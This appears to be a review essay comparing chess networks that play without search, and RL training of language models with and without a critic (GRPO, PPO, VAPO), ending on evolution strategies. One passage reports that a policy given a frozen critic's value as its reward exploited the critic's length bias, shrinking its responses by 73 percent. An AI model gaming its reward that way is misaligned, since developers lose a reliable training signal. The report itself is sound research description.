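The 270-million-parameter network's rating depends heavily on its opponents. In fast games on Lichess, it reached 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are poorly calibrated against each other, and because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ruoss and colleagues call its play against people grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because the evidence comes from fast online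 games and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

The networks were also weaker in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, the 9-million-parameter network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The values it had learned did not work equally well for every arrangement of pieces.

### Why copying the best move works less well

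To compare the three targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on positions from one million games. They measured how many puzzles each network solved, how often it chose Stockfish's best move, and how closely its ranking of the legal moves matched Stockfish's. A ranking score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Ranking agreement |
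|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

Action values had an advantage in this experiment because the same games supplied 1.6 billion of them but only about 55 million state values or best moves. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each target and had the networks play one another. The ratings below are relative to the cloned network.

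| Target | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 |
| State value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

When trained on equal numbers of examples, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network. This also suggests that receiving the position after a move as input was not a great advantage, because the action-value network did as well without it. The cloned network remained about 250 Elo points behind both, so either should score about 80 percent against it.

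The researchers' main explanation is that the cloning data contain less information, because a best-move label discards everything in the evaluations except which move came first. Label size alone cannot explain the difference, because the small networks sorted values into 32 bins, so a value label could carry at most 5 bits of information, and naming one of 30 moves takes about 4.9. Each best-move label also took about 30 times as much computing to produce as one state value, because Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move.

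What the labels describe seems to matter more. In the example with moves A, B and C, cloning treats B and C as equally wrong, even though C loses and B is almost as good as A. If two moves tie, the label names one arbitrarily, and the network has to try to predict which. A network trained on action values learns directly that B is good and C is a blunder. State-value training gives only one number per position, but human games include the positions that follow mistakes, so the network also learns what bad moves lead to.

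The measurements fit this account. The cloned network chose Stockfish's best move almost as often as the state-value network did, but its ranking of the moves agreed with Stockfish's only about half as well, so it had less to guide it to a good alternative when it missed the best move. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not report how bad each network's mistakes were.

Even in the control, the value networks used about 30 times as much computing per decision as the cloned network. A larger cloned network that used the same amount might have closed some of the gap.

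Ruoss and colleagues suspected that a network trained on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, instead of only its first choice, would largely catch up with one trained on values, but they did not test this. AlphaZero and Leela provide something close to a test because their policies learn the whole distribution of a search's visits, in which a nearly equal second move can get a large share. AlphaZero was 215 Elo points weaker when it played from its policy than from its values, and Leela was 126 points weaker. The gap for the cloned network was 264 points.

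The smaller gaps fit the suspicion, but differences in training data could also explain them. In the Stockfish experiment, the value networks learned from search evaluations, while the cloned network learned from only a single move for each position. In AlphaZero, the policy has richer targets than the values do. The gap could therefore shrink because the policy has better training data or because the values have worse data. Separating these causes would require training a policy and a value network on the same Stockfish evaluations, with the policy learning a full distribution over moves.

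### Failing to finish won games

Choosing the move with the highest value has its own drawback, because the values barely distinguish between moves that win easily. The 270-million-parameter network sorts win percentages into 128 bins, and the top bin covers everything above 99.2 percent. That bin includes any lead of more than about 13 pawns. It also includes every forced checkmate, however many moves it takes, because the researchers gave all of them a value of 100 percent.

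In one game against a human, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it chose a line that took five. The longer line would still win if the network completed it, but the network has no memory of its plan and may start a different winning line on the next move. It can keep switching until it draws, or until it makes a mistake and loses.

In games against people and programs, the network needed help from Stockfish, which does search, to finish some of its games. If the network's top five moves all had values above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, the agent played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. Another rule set the value of a move to 50 percent if it would cause an immediate draw by repetition, which the network could not detect from the current position alone.

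The source of the training values adds to the problem of coarse bins. These networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so a value of 100 percent means that Stockfish would be expected to win, but the network has to finish the game itself. If it had a 1 percent chance of throwing away the win on each move, the risk over 50 moves would be about 40 percent. Values that predicted the network's own results would favour quick wins, because slow ones would succeed less often.

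Discounting is another way to make quick wins worth more. For this reason, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, multiplied values by 0.99 for each move by either side. Checkmate in three takes five such moves and would be worth 0.951, while checkmate in five takes nine and would be worth 0.914. Braun did not establish that discounting improved play. A search can also reach the checkmate itself, so it does not have to choose between almost identical estimates.

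### How strong policy-only play has become

The strongest policies for searchless play come from distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger system. AlphaZero does this repeatedly during training. The Leela project has also done it in one step, by training a new network on games that an earlier one played with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network trained this way.

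Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer with about 240 million parameters on 500 million such games, generated by a network that searched 600 positions per move. The transformer was rated 2347 when it chose moves with its policy and 2385 when it chose them with its values, on a scale where the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues is fixed at 2299.

A later version did better with fewer parameters. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) held a new tournament on the same scale and estimated how much computation each agent needed per decision.

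| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, 191 million parameters | Policy only | 2374 ± 37 | 7.6 |
| Leela transformer, 191 million parameters | Values, one move ahead | 2466 ± 36 | 152 |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million parameters | Policy only | 2096 ± 40 | 12.5 |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million parameters | Values, one move ahead | 2168 ± 36 | 249 |
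| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 270 million parameters | Action values | 2299 ± 36 | 427 |

A policy that runs once per move now beats the large action-value network with less than a fiftieth of the computing. Using values makes the same Leela transformer 92 points stronger, but takes 20 times as much computing. An agent with little time or energy for each decision might do better without values.

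Much of the improvement came from the architecture. The convolutional network passes information between neighbouring squares, one step at a time, while the transformer can connect distant squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) had already estimated that the policy of Leela's best transformer was nearly 300 points stronger than that of its best convolutional network, which agrees with the tournament gap of 278 points. The gap also shows that a policy's rating depends as much on the network's design as on the targets it learned from.

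Other researchers have changed the teacher or the way moves are chosen. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a searchless transformer that learned from Stockfish 17. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) uses a learned map of positions whose regions correspond to different chances of winning.

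Distillation still loses much of the search's strength. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network, with 6.3 million parameters, for two and a half days on eight processors. Its policy was trained on searches that grew from 300 to 800 simulations per move. He then rated the network at different search budgets. These ratings use a scale based on Stockfish 13 and aren't comparable with the ones above.

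| Simulations per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The policy was about 800 points weaker than a search of 100 simulations, even though it had learned from much longer searches. A small network may lack the capacity to reproduce the results of those searches. Play in chess kept improving with more search, unlike in the Atari games where MuZero gained little beyond 100 simulations.

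Braun also tried to save computation by predicting which positions needed less search. The resulting policy targets were fairly close to those from deeper searches, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker. One explanation he offers is that short searches mostly reproduced the network's existing predictions.

### Training beyond the search's example

A distilled policy may be poorly suited to playing without search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that does not search. The training games also came from a player that did search, so a weaker searchless player will reach positions that those games rarely covered.

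They therefore trained the Leela transformer further through self-play without search. They used actor-critic learning, with the network's own value output as the critic, and added a penalty to keep the policy from dropping moves that the original network rated highly.

After 2,000 updates, the best version rated about 17 points above the original, with a margin of error of 8. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. This was the highest rating among many configurations, each trained once, so some of the gain may be luck. Policy-only play in late 2026 stands at roughly 2400 on this scale. That is far below the 2858 that an older Leela network reached with 400 simulations, although the ratings come from different tournaments.

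The extra training helped more with tactics, raising the share of forced mates in four that the policy solved from 77 to 81 percent. The original policy's accuracy fell steadily with the length of the mate, from 99.9 percent for mate in one to 58 percent for mate in five.

The policy sometimes failed to choose the winning move even when the value output favoured it. In one puzzle, the policy ranked the winning queen sacrifice third, although the value output gave an expected score of 100 percent after the sacrifice and at most 62 percent after the other moves considered. The value output also favoured the winning move in four of the five other positions illustrated. The researchers picked all six from puzzles that the network solved after further training, so the examples do not show how often this happens. The 92-point advantage of playing by values suggests that it is not rare.

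Puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network only on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. So the tournament between networks trained on equal numbers of examples is better evidence against copying moves than the puzzle results are.

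### Playing without search is not playing without values

Most of these programs use no search when they play, but values helped to train all of them.

| Agent | Values in training | Values in choosing | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value network | Stockfish's evaluations are the labels | Yes | No |
| Cloned network | Stockfish's evaluations determine which move to copy | No | No |
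| Leela, policy only | Values guide the searches that the policy copies | No | No |
| Leela, values only | The network learns to predict game results | Yes | One move ahead |
| Leela, full program | As for the two versions above | Yes | Yes |

The 270-million-parameter network is a clear example of an agent that plays without search by representing expected values. It estimates the value of each legal move separately and plays the move with the highest estimate. Its success is evidence for choosing moves by their estimated values.

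Leela's policy is the more interesting case for Spurrett's hypothesis because it plays well without consulting values. Its rating of 2374 shows that an agent can choose moves without them, even in a game as complex as chess. But the policy learned from 600-position searches, which played better than the earlier policy largely because they used values, and training transferred some of that advantage to the new policy. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that games generated by convolutional networks and by transformers produced almost equally strong students. They concluded that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the type of network it uses.

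GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned mainly by predicting text, is the closest thing in these comparisons to a player without computed values. It can continue a chess game from a list of the moves so far. It reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess, compared with 2224 for Leela's policy and 2299 for the large action-value network. We can't attribute this gap to values, because the language model was not built for chess. We also can't attribute its success to the absence of values, because its training text may include games played by chess programs.

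A distilled chess policy learns from a teacher that has already compared the options, but an animal's fixed responses have no such teacher. If natural selection produced those responses directly, they became good without any estimates of value, which no distilled chess policy has done. A habit that an animal learned from values earlier in its life would be a closer match. Distillation makes it plausible that such a habit could work well after the animal stopped consulting the values, but it does not show that the animal could have acquired the habit without them.

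## Training runs with and without a critic

Chess policies that play without search still learn from a teacher that uses values. In critic-free reinforcement learning, the policy instead learns from the results of its own attempts, and no network estimates values at any stage. Most developers of language models now train this way, and several research groups have trained the same model with and without a critic to measure what the critic adds. In all the runs with a critic, it only helps train the policy, which then acts without it.

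### Judging each attempt against a group

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. It keeps most of PPO but replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. The model attempts the same prompt G times, and a checker or reward model scores each attempt. The advantage of attempt i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

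Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and solves it twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

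Dividing by σ gives more weight to rare results. A single correct answer among eight would get +2.65. The division can do harm when rewards vary continuously, because a group whose results barely differ counts as much as one with large differences. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

GRPO estimates the value of a prompt afresh each time from the group average instead of learning to predict it, and the estimate is rough. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, calculate that if half of all attempts succeed, the average of the other attempts in a group of 8 has a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the group to 16 lowers this only to 0.13. The estimate also stays the same from the first token to the last, whereas a critic can revise its estimate during the attempt.

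### Why developers dropped the critic

When developers first trained language models on human feedback, they usually used PPO, with a critic made from a copy of the language model. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) notes that this typically meant holding four large models in memory: the policy, the critic, a reward model and a fixed reference copy of the policy. Only the policy and the critic need training, and GRPO removes the critic.

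In 2025 DeepSeek showed with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that GRPO could produce strong results, and most open-source developers adopted it. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), these developers objected to critics' unreliable estimates as well as their cost.

The evidence that critics were unreliable was weaker than the change suggests. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers reported comparing only two settings of λ for long responses, 0.95 and 1.0. At 0.95, the credit in a response of thousands of tokens depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates, while at 1.0 the critic serves only as a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues tried a setting between these two, λ = 0.999888, which keeps 40 percent of the final reward's weight at the start of an 8,192-token response, and their models learned clearly better than at 1.0.

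### Varying the batch size

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, which is the number of attempts in each policy update. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods updated the policy with the same objective but calculated advantages differently.

| Task | Longest attempt | Batch sizes | Runs per condition |
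|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and HalfCheetah | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4 to 65,536 | 5 |
| Maths problems | 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks | 64 turns and 65,536 tokens | 128 to 2,048 | 1 |

In Pendulum, the agent uses one motor to swing a pole upright and keep it there. In HalfCheetah, it controls the six joints of a simulated runner. A terminal agent types commands into a computer to complete a task, and hidden tests check the result. The language models were small, with 3 billion parameters for maths and 4 billion for the terminal tasks.

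The researchers also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. They set λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the length of the attempt, so λ rises with length. At the first step of a long attempt, the actual result keeps almost no weight with α = 0.1, and the advantage comes from bootstrapping. The result keeps about 14 percent of the weight with α = 0.5 and about 51 percent with α = 1.5.

The next table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO was ahead, or PPO was no longer ahead. A method counted as ahead if it led by more than twice the standard error.

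| Task | Actions | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
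| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Maths | – | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal | – | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

In Pendulum with heavy bootstrapping, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to beat PPO when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah, the harder of the two control tasks, GRPO did worse against PPO at every matched length and α.

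PPO did about as well without bootstrapping (λ = 1). In the control tasks, scores at λ = 1 were within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic that only supplies a baseline therefore provided nearly all of the benefit at that setting.

The design of these control tasks probably exaggerates that benefit. The simulators normally give a reward at every step, but Wei and colleagues added up the rewards and gave the total at the end. GRPO therefore credited each action with rewards earned before it. The critic received the running total as an extra input, so it could subtract those earlier rewards. With the original step-by-step rewards, a learner can leave out past rewards without a critic.

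### Direction and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossovers by how well each method estimates the direction of the policy gradient. They focus on direction because common optimisers largely ignore the gradient's size. Two numbers describe each method. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average estimate and the true gradient, so c = 1 means that the estimate is right on average. Its noise scale ν is the variance of a single attempt's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. With B attempts per update, the expected cosine is approximately

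c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches shrink the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above c. A critic usually lowers ν, and bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000.

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

PPO has the better direction up to a batch size of about 4,300, and GRPO does beyond that. Less bootstrapping brings PPO's alignment closer to 1, so GRPO overtakes it at a larger batch size or not at all.

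The researchers also derived a bound on how noise grows with the length of an attempt. They considered the simplest estimator, which multiplies the final reward by the sum of ∇log π over all H actions. Given everything that has happened so far, ∇log π averages to zero at each step. The contributions of different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squared lengths add up. If each is at most C on average and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most CH. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient g gives

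ν ≤ CH/‖g‖² − 1

So the noise scale can grow in proportion to H, as long as the true gradient does not shrink. The bound doesn't cover GRPO's group average or PPO's bootstrapped advantages. It is also only an upper limit, so it can't be used to predict where the two methods cross.

To test the account, Wei and colleagues saved policies during training and ran about two million episodes with each to calculate a nearly exact gradient. Their formula predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's after the start of training, as expected. But PPO's noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not always reduce noise.

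As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. In Pendulum it had already reached 447 at 25 actions, but the crossover with heavy bootstrapping moved from 256 to 65,536 between 25 and 200 actions, so GRPO's noise alone can't explain that jump. PPO's own noise and alignment also matter, and the two methods follow different paths over thousands of updates, which an analysis of single gradients leaves out.

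### Language models and the price of an attempt

The same pattern appeared in the language models. The table gives average test scores in percent, using the best version of PPO at each batch size, which slightly favours PPO.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
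| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

On terminal tasks, the critic's lead reached 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, and PPO scored as well there as GRPO did with four times as many attempts. In maths, batch size mattered more than the choice of method. Increasing the attempts per update from 4 to 1,024 raised GRPO's score by 8 points, while the critic added at most 2.7.

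PPO needs only one attempt per prompt, so its batches can cover up to 16 times as many prompts as GRPO batches of the same size. Wei and colleagues checked whether GRPO's groups were too large. At the largest batch size they checked, no other group size would have given GRPO a much better gradient direction.

A critic takes computing time, but so does generating attempts by terminal agents, which took about 80 percent of GRPO's computing. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic in advance, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all of them to this run raises its total to 141, still under half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computing.

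Pretraining weakens the evidence for the critic at the smallest maths batch size, 4. The critic learned from 3,200 attempts before policy training began, and the policy itself trained on only 3,200, so PPO had twice as much data as GRPO. The terminal result still holds when pretraining is counted, because PPO's 25,600 attempts and the critic's 16,000 together come to less than half of GRPO's 102,400.

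A more serious weakness of the terminal experiment is that Wei and colleagues trained each version only once. Their error margins come from testing the same trained model eight times, so a lucky training run could account for part of the 5.9 points. The critic, unlike the policy, also saw each task's grading tests and the intended final state of the computer. In maths, where the critic saw reference solutions, they trained a second critic without them. The resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems, so the extra information mattered little there. They did not repeat this check on terminal tasks, where a critic may find it harder to tell whether a half-finished job is going well.

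### Classical control with eight episodes per update

de Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with critic-free learning on five standard control tasks, using ten training runs per condition. Besides GRPO, they tried subtracting no baseline, a random number, the average of the current batch, and a running average of past results. All of these performed about equally, and PPO with its critic did much better than any of them on Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

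The exception was CartPole, the short pole-balancing task, where the critic-free methods often did better than PPO. PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. The researchers had not tuned PPO for this task, so too many updates on the same data may have caused the decline, rather than a fault in the critic.

Without discounting, none of the critic-free methods learned in HalfCheetah. GRPO made progress there with a discount of 0.9, which limits each action's credit mainly to the next few dozen rewards. HalfCheetah episodes run for a fixed time however badly the agent moves, whereas a mistake in CartPole ends the episode and clearly lowers the total reward. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that early endings separate good attempts from bad ones well enough for a single score per episode to be useful.

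GRPO was at a disadvantage in these experiments for two reasons. First, episodes in a group started from different states, so part of the difference between their returns came from where they started. Groups of 8 usually did better than larger groups of up to 64, and the researchers thought this might be because larger groups mixed more unrelated episodes. Second, PPO updated its policy after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the critic-free methods updated only after whole episodes. With the same limit of a million steps, PPO could make many more updates on the longer tasks.

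A critic can estimate the rest of an unfinished episode, so more frequent updates are partly a benefit of having one. When de Oliveira and colleagues made PPO wait for complete episodes, performance fell sharply on HalfCheetah and somewhat on Acrobot, but improved on CartPole. Wei and colleagues found that removing bootstrapping had only a small effect, but their runs gave PPO the same number of updates either way, which may explain the difference. The groups of eight episodes are also at the small end of the batch sizes that Wei and colleagues tested, where they too found that a critic helps most.

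### Repairing the critic

Ordinary PPO can fail on long reasoning. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 5 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model's responses became short, and it started answering without reasoning first. The researchers blamed the critic, which they had built from a reward model that scored finished answers and tended to give low scores to unfinished ones. With λ = 0.95, the actual result carried too little weight to correct this bias.

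They made seven changes to PPO, three of which concerned the critic. They trained the critic before the policy, set λ to 1 for the critic's own targets, and introduced the length-dependent λ that Wei and colleagues later used.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
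| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved critic-free method | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

A poorly trained critic was therefore worse than none. The 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the benefit of a good critic, because VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that step, VAPO scored 54, which is 4 points above DAPO. The DAPO score came from an earlier project, and Yue and colleagues did not train a version of VAPO that removed the critic but kept all their other changes.

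Li and colleagues attribute the instability to large policy updates instead. In their early runs, they made 2 to 16 updates on the same batch, and the policy's choices became either almost fixed or steadily more random, both with and without a trainable critic. When they made one small update per batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. Both explanations may be right, since bad values and large updates can each destabilize a policy.

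Making the critic larger does not necessarily help. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve maths problems from partly written solutions. All sizes made similar errors, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The researchers argue that some values take more steps of calculation to work out than a network can do in one pass. They therefore built a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10.

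Larger versions of these critics were more accurate. Given eight possible next steps, the generative critic picked the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for guessing. Policies trained with it averaged 51.9 percent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.2 for GRPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from two of the six benchmarks, and each training step used about 2.1 times as much computation as in ordinary PPO.

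Shan and colleagues also used GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model, to estimate the values. Its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 is better at mathematics, but an accurate value estimate must also reflect the abilities of the policy that will finish the solution, and GPT-5 had little information about how often that policy makes mistakes.

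Venkatraman and colleagues tried to make value estimation easier by giving the critic information hidden from the policy. The version of their 4-billion-parameter model with this critic did best in all four settings they tested. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came in Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn and the critic was given the solved grid.

Sudoku is also where the ordinary critic did worse than the group-average baseline. To judge a half-filled grid without the solution, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle itself. A long task therefore makes an accurate critic more useful but can also make accuracy harder to reach. Venkatraman and colleagues offer a partial remedy called TETHER, which mixes the two baselines and gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. It beat the ordinary critic in every test but fell short of the group average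 in Sudoku. All methods had the same number of attempts in these comparisons, but those with critics used more computing.

### A frozen critic as the reward

A good critic can also supply the reward. Li and colleagues trained a critic with PPO, froze it, and then used its prediction at the end of each attempt as the reward, without checking any more answers. After 300 further steps, the policy averaged 41.1 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for PPO with checked answers and 40.0 for the policy both started from. The similar scores are weak evidence that a critic can replace checked answers, because neither method improved much on the starting policy. The critic had also learned from about 560,000 checked attempts before it was frozen, so its rewards still depended on earlier answer checking.

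The critic gave longer attempts lower values than shorter attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. When the raw value served as the reward, the policy exploited this bias, and its responses shrank by 73 percent within 100 steps. Correcting for length and converting the value to pass or fail kept training stable. A value estimate that works as a baseline can therefore fail as a reward, because errors in a baseline mostly add noise, while errors in a reward change what the policy learns to do.

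Li and colleagues also measured when the critic's predictions became useful. After only 256 tokens, the predictions distinguished attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, mainly because they reflected how hard each problem was. To remove the effect of problem difficulty, the researchers measured how often the critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem, where guessing gives 50 percent. The rate was 60 percent after 1,024 tokens and 84 percent after 4,096. Early in an attempt, this critic therefore provided little information beyond what a group average would give. Most of its advantage over GRPO would have to come later, once the attempts had diverged.

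### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO works very well without a critic on responses thousands of tokens long, which is puzzling if critics assign credit more precisely. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that critic-free training already carries information about values.

They start with a case where the next state and the reward change smoothly with the agent's actions. Training can then work backwards through an episode, without a critic, to calculate how the return would change if the state at each step were slightly different. The average of this quantity over the random events that follow is the slope of the value function at that state, ∂V/∂s, which they call the value gradient.

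Language models break this chain because they choose each token at random from a list, and a choice between separate tokens has no slope. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that some of the training signal still gets through, because a transformer's attention mechanism connects each position directly to earlier ones, and the signal can flow back along those connections without passing through the choice of token. They derive an upper limit on the lost signal that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token, and pretrained models are fairly certain of most tokens.

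Their experiment tests this only weakly. They took 1-billion-parameter models from 20 points in pretraining and used GRPO to teach them to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. A score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with how much each model improved. But the answer was a single token, so there was no long sequence over which to assign credit. The reward was also a smooth function of the model's output, unlike the pass-or-fail rewards of most reasoning training.

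Even if the theory is right, a value gradient is not an explicit representation of expected value. It indicates how a change in the state would affect the return, but it doesn't give the return expected from that state, so an agent could not use it to compare two distant situations. It is also calculated backward after an attempt has finished, and the agent does not store it.

GRPO's group average is closer to a tokened expected value, because it estimates how well the model will do on a prompt. But the training program calculates the average from results already obtained, so the model never has it before acting. The program then discards the average and doesn't reuse it for the next prompt. A critic uses what it learned from earlier prompts to predict results on new ones, and the comparisons with GRPO measure how much this helps.

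### When a critic is worth training

Task length is the best-supported explanation, because Wei and colleagues varied only the length of each control task. GRPO led at almost every batch size when episodes lasted 5 actions, but seldom when they lasted 200. The change in results between maths and terminal tasks is consistent with this, but those tasks differ in many other ways.

A critic is more useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or resources, because the developer can then run only small batches. A terminal agent needs a separate simulated computer for every attempt, and a robot would need real time and might break. When attempts are easy to run, a developer can increase the batch until the noise averages out, and the critic then adds computation without improving the policy. Easy restarts also help GRPO, which has to begin many attempts from the same point. A developer can restart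 a language model from the same prompt any number of times, whereas the control tasks used by de Oliveira and colleagues began each episode in a slightly different state.

A critic should also be more useful when the only reward comes at the end, because nothing else indicates which of many actions mattered. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments varied only the timing of rewards. A critic can also help when rewards are frequent. PPO's critic made a large difference on HalfCheetah, which in its standard form gives a reward at every step.

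These benefits all depend on learning reasonably accurate values. Ordinary PPO on long mathematical reasoning and the ordinary critic in Sudoku both did worse than GRPO. In both cases, the tasks were long and the rewards came late.

The animals in Spurrett's argument face conditions that favour a critic. An animal gets one attempt at a time, and each attempt takes time and energy. It can't use GRPO's method because it can't repeat the same situation several times and compare the results. It could still learn without a critic by comparing each result with a running average of its past results. De Oliveira and colleagues tested that baseline, and it performed much worse than PPO's critic on every task except CartPole.

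## Evolutionary and other training that uses no value function

Critic-free learners such as GRPO still give credit to actions, making each one more or less likely depending on how the attempt turned out. In natural selection, an animal's genes spread or disappear according to how many offspring it leaves over its whole life, and nothing records which of its actions helped. Some training methods similarly vary whole policies, score each one by its results and build on the better ones, without estimating any values.

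### How evolution strategies work

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) traces evolution strategies (ES) to Ingo Rechenberg's work in the late 1960s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues used ES to train deep networks at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

Each round starts from one set of policy weights, θ. The program makes n copies and adds random noise to each, so copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ contains one random number for every weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. Each copy then plays a whole episode, and the program records its return, Fᵢ. Finally, the program updates the original weights:

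θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate. Changes that came with high returns pull the weights further in their direction than changes that came with low returns, so on average the weights move towards better policies.

The rat in the two-port task has only one policy parameter, θ, which is about 1.10 when the rat chooses port A 75 percent of the time. Suppose θ is 1 higher in one copy of the rat and 1 lower in another. The first copy chooses A 89 percent of the time and gets water on 64 percent of trials. The second chooses A 52 percent of the time and gets water on 51 percent. Half the difference between their success rates is 0.066, close to the exact policy gradient of 0.0675.

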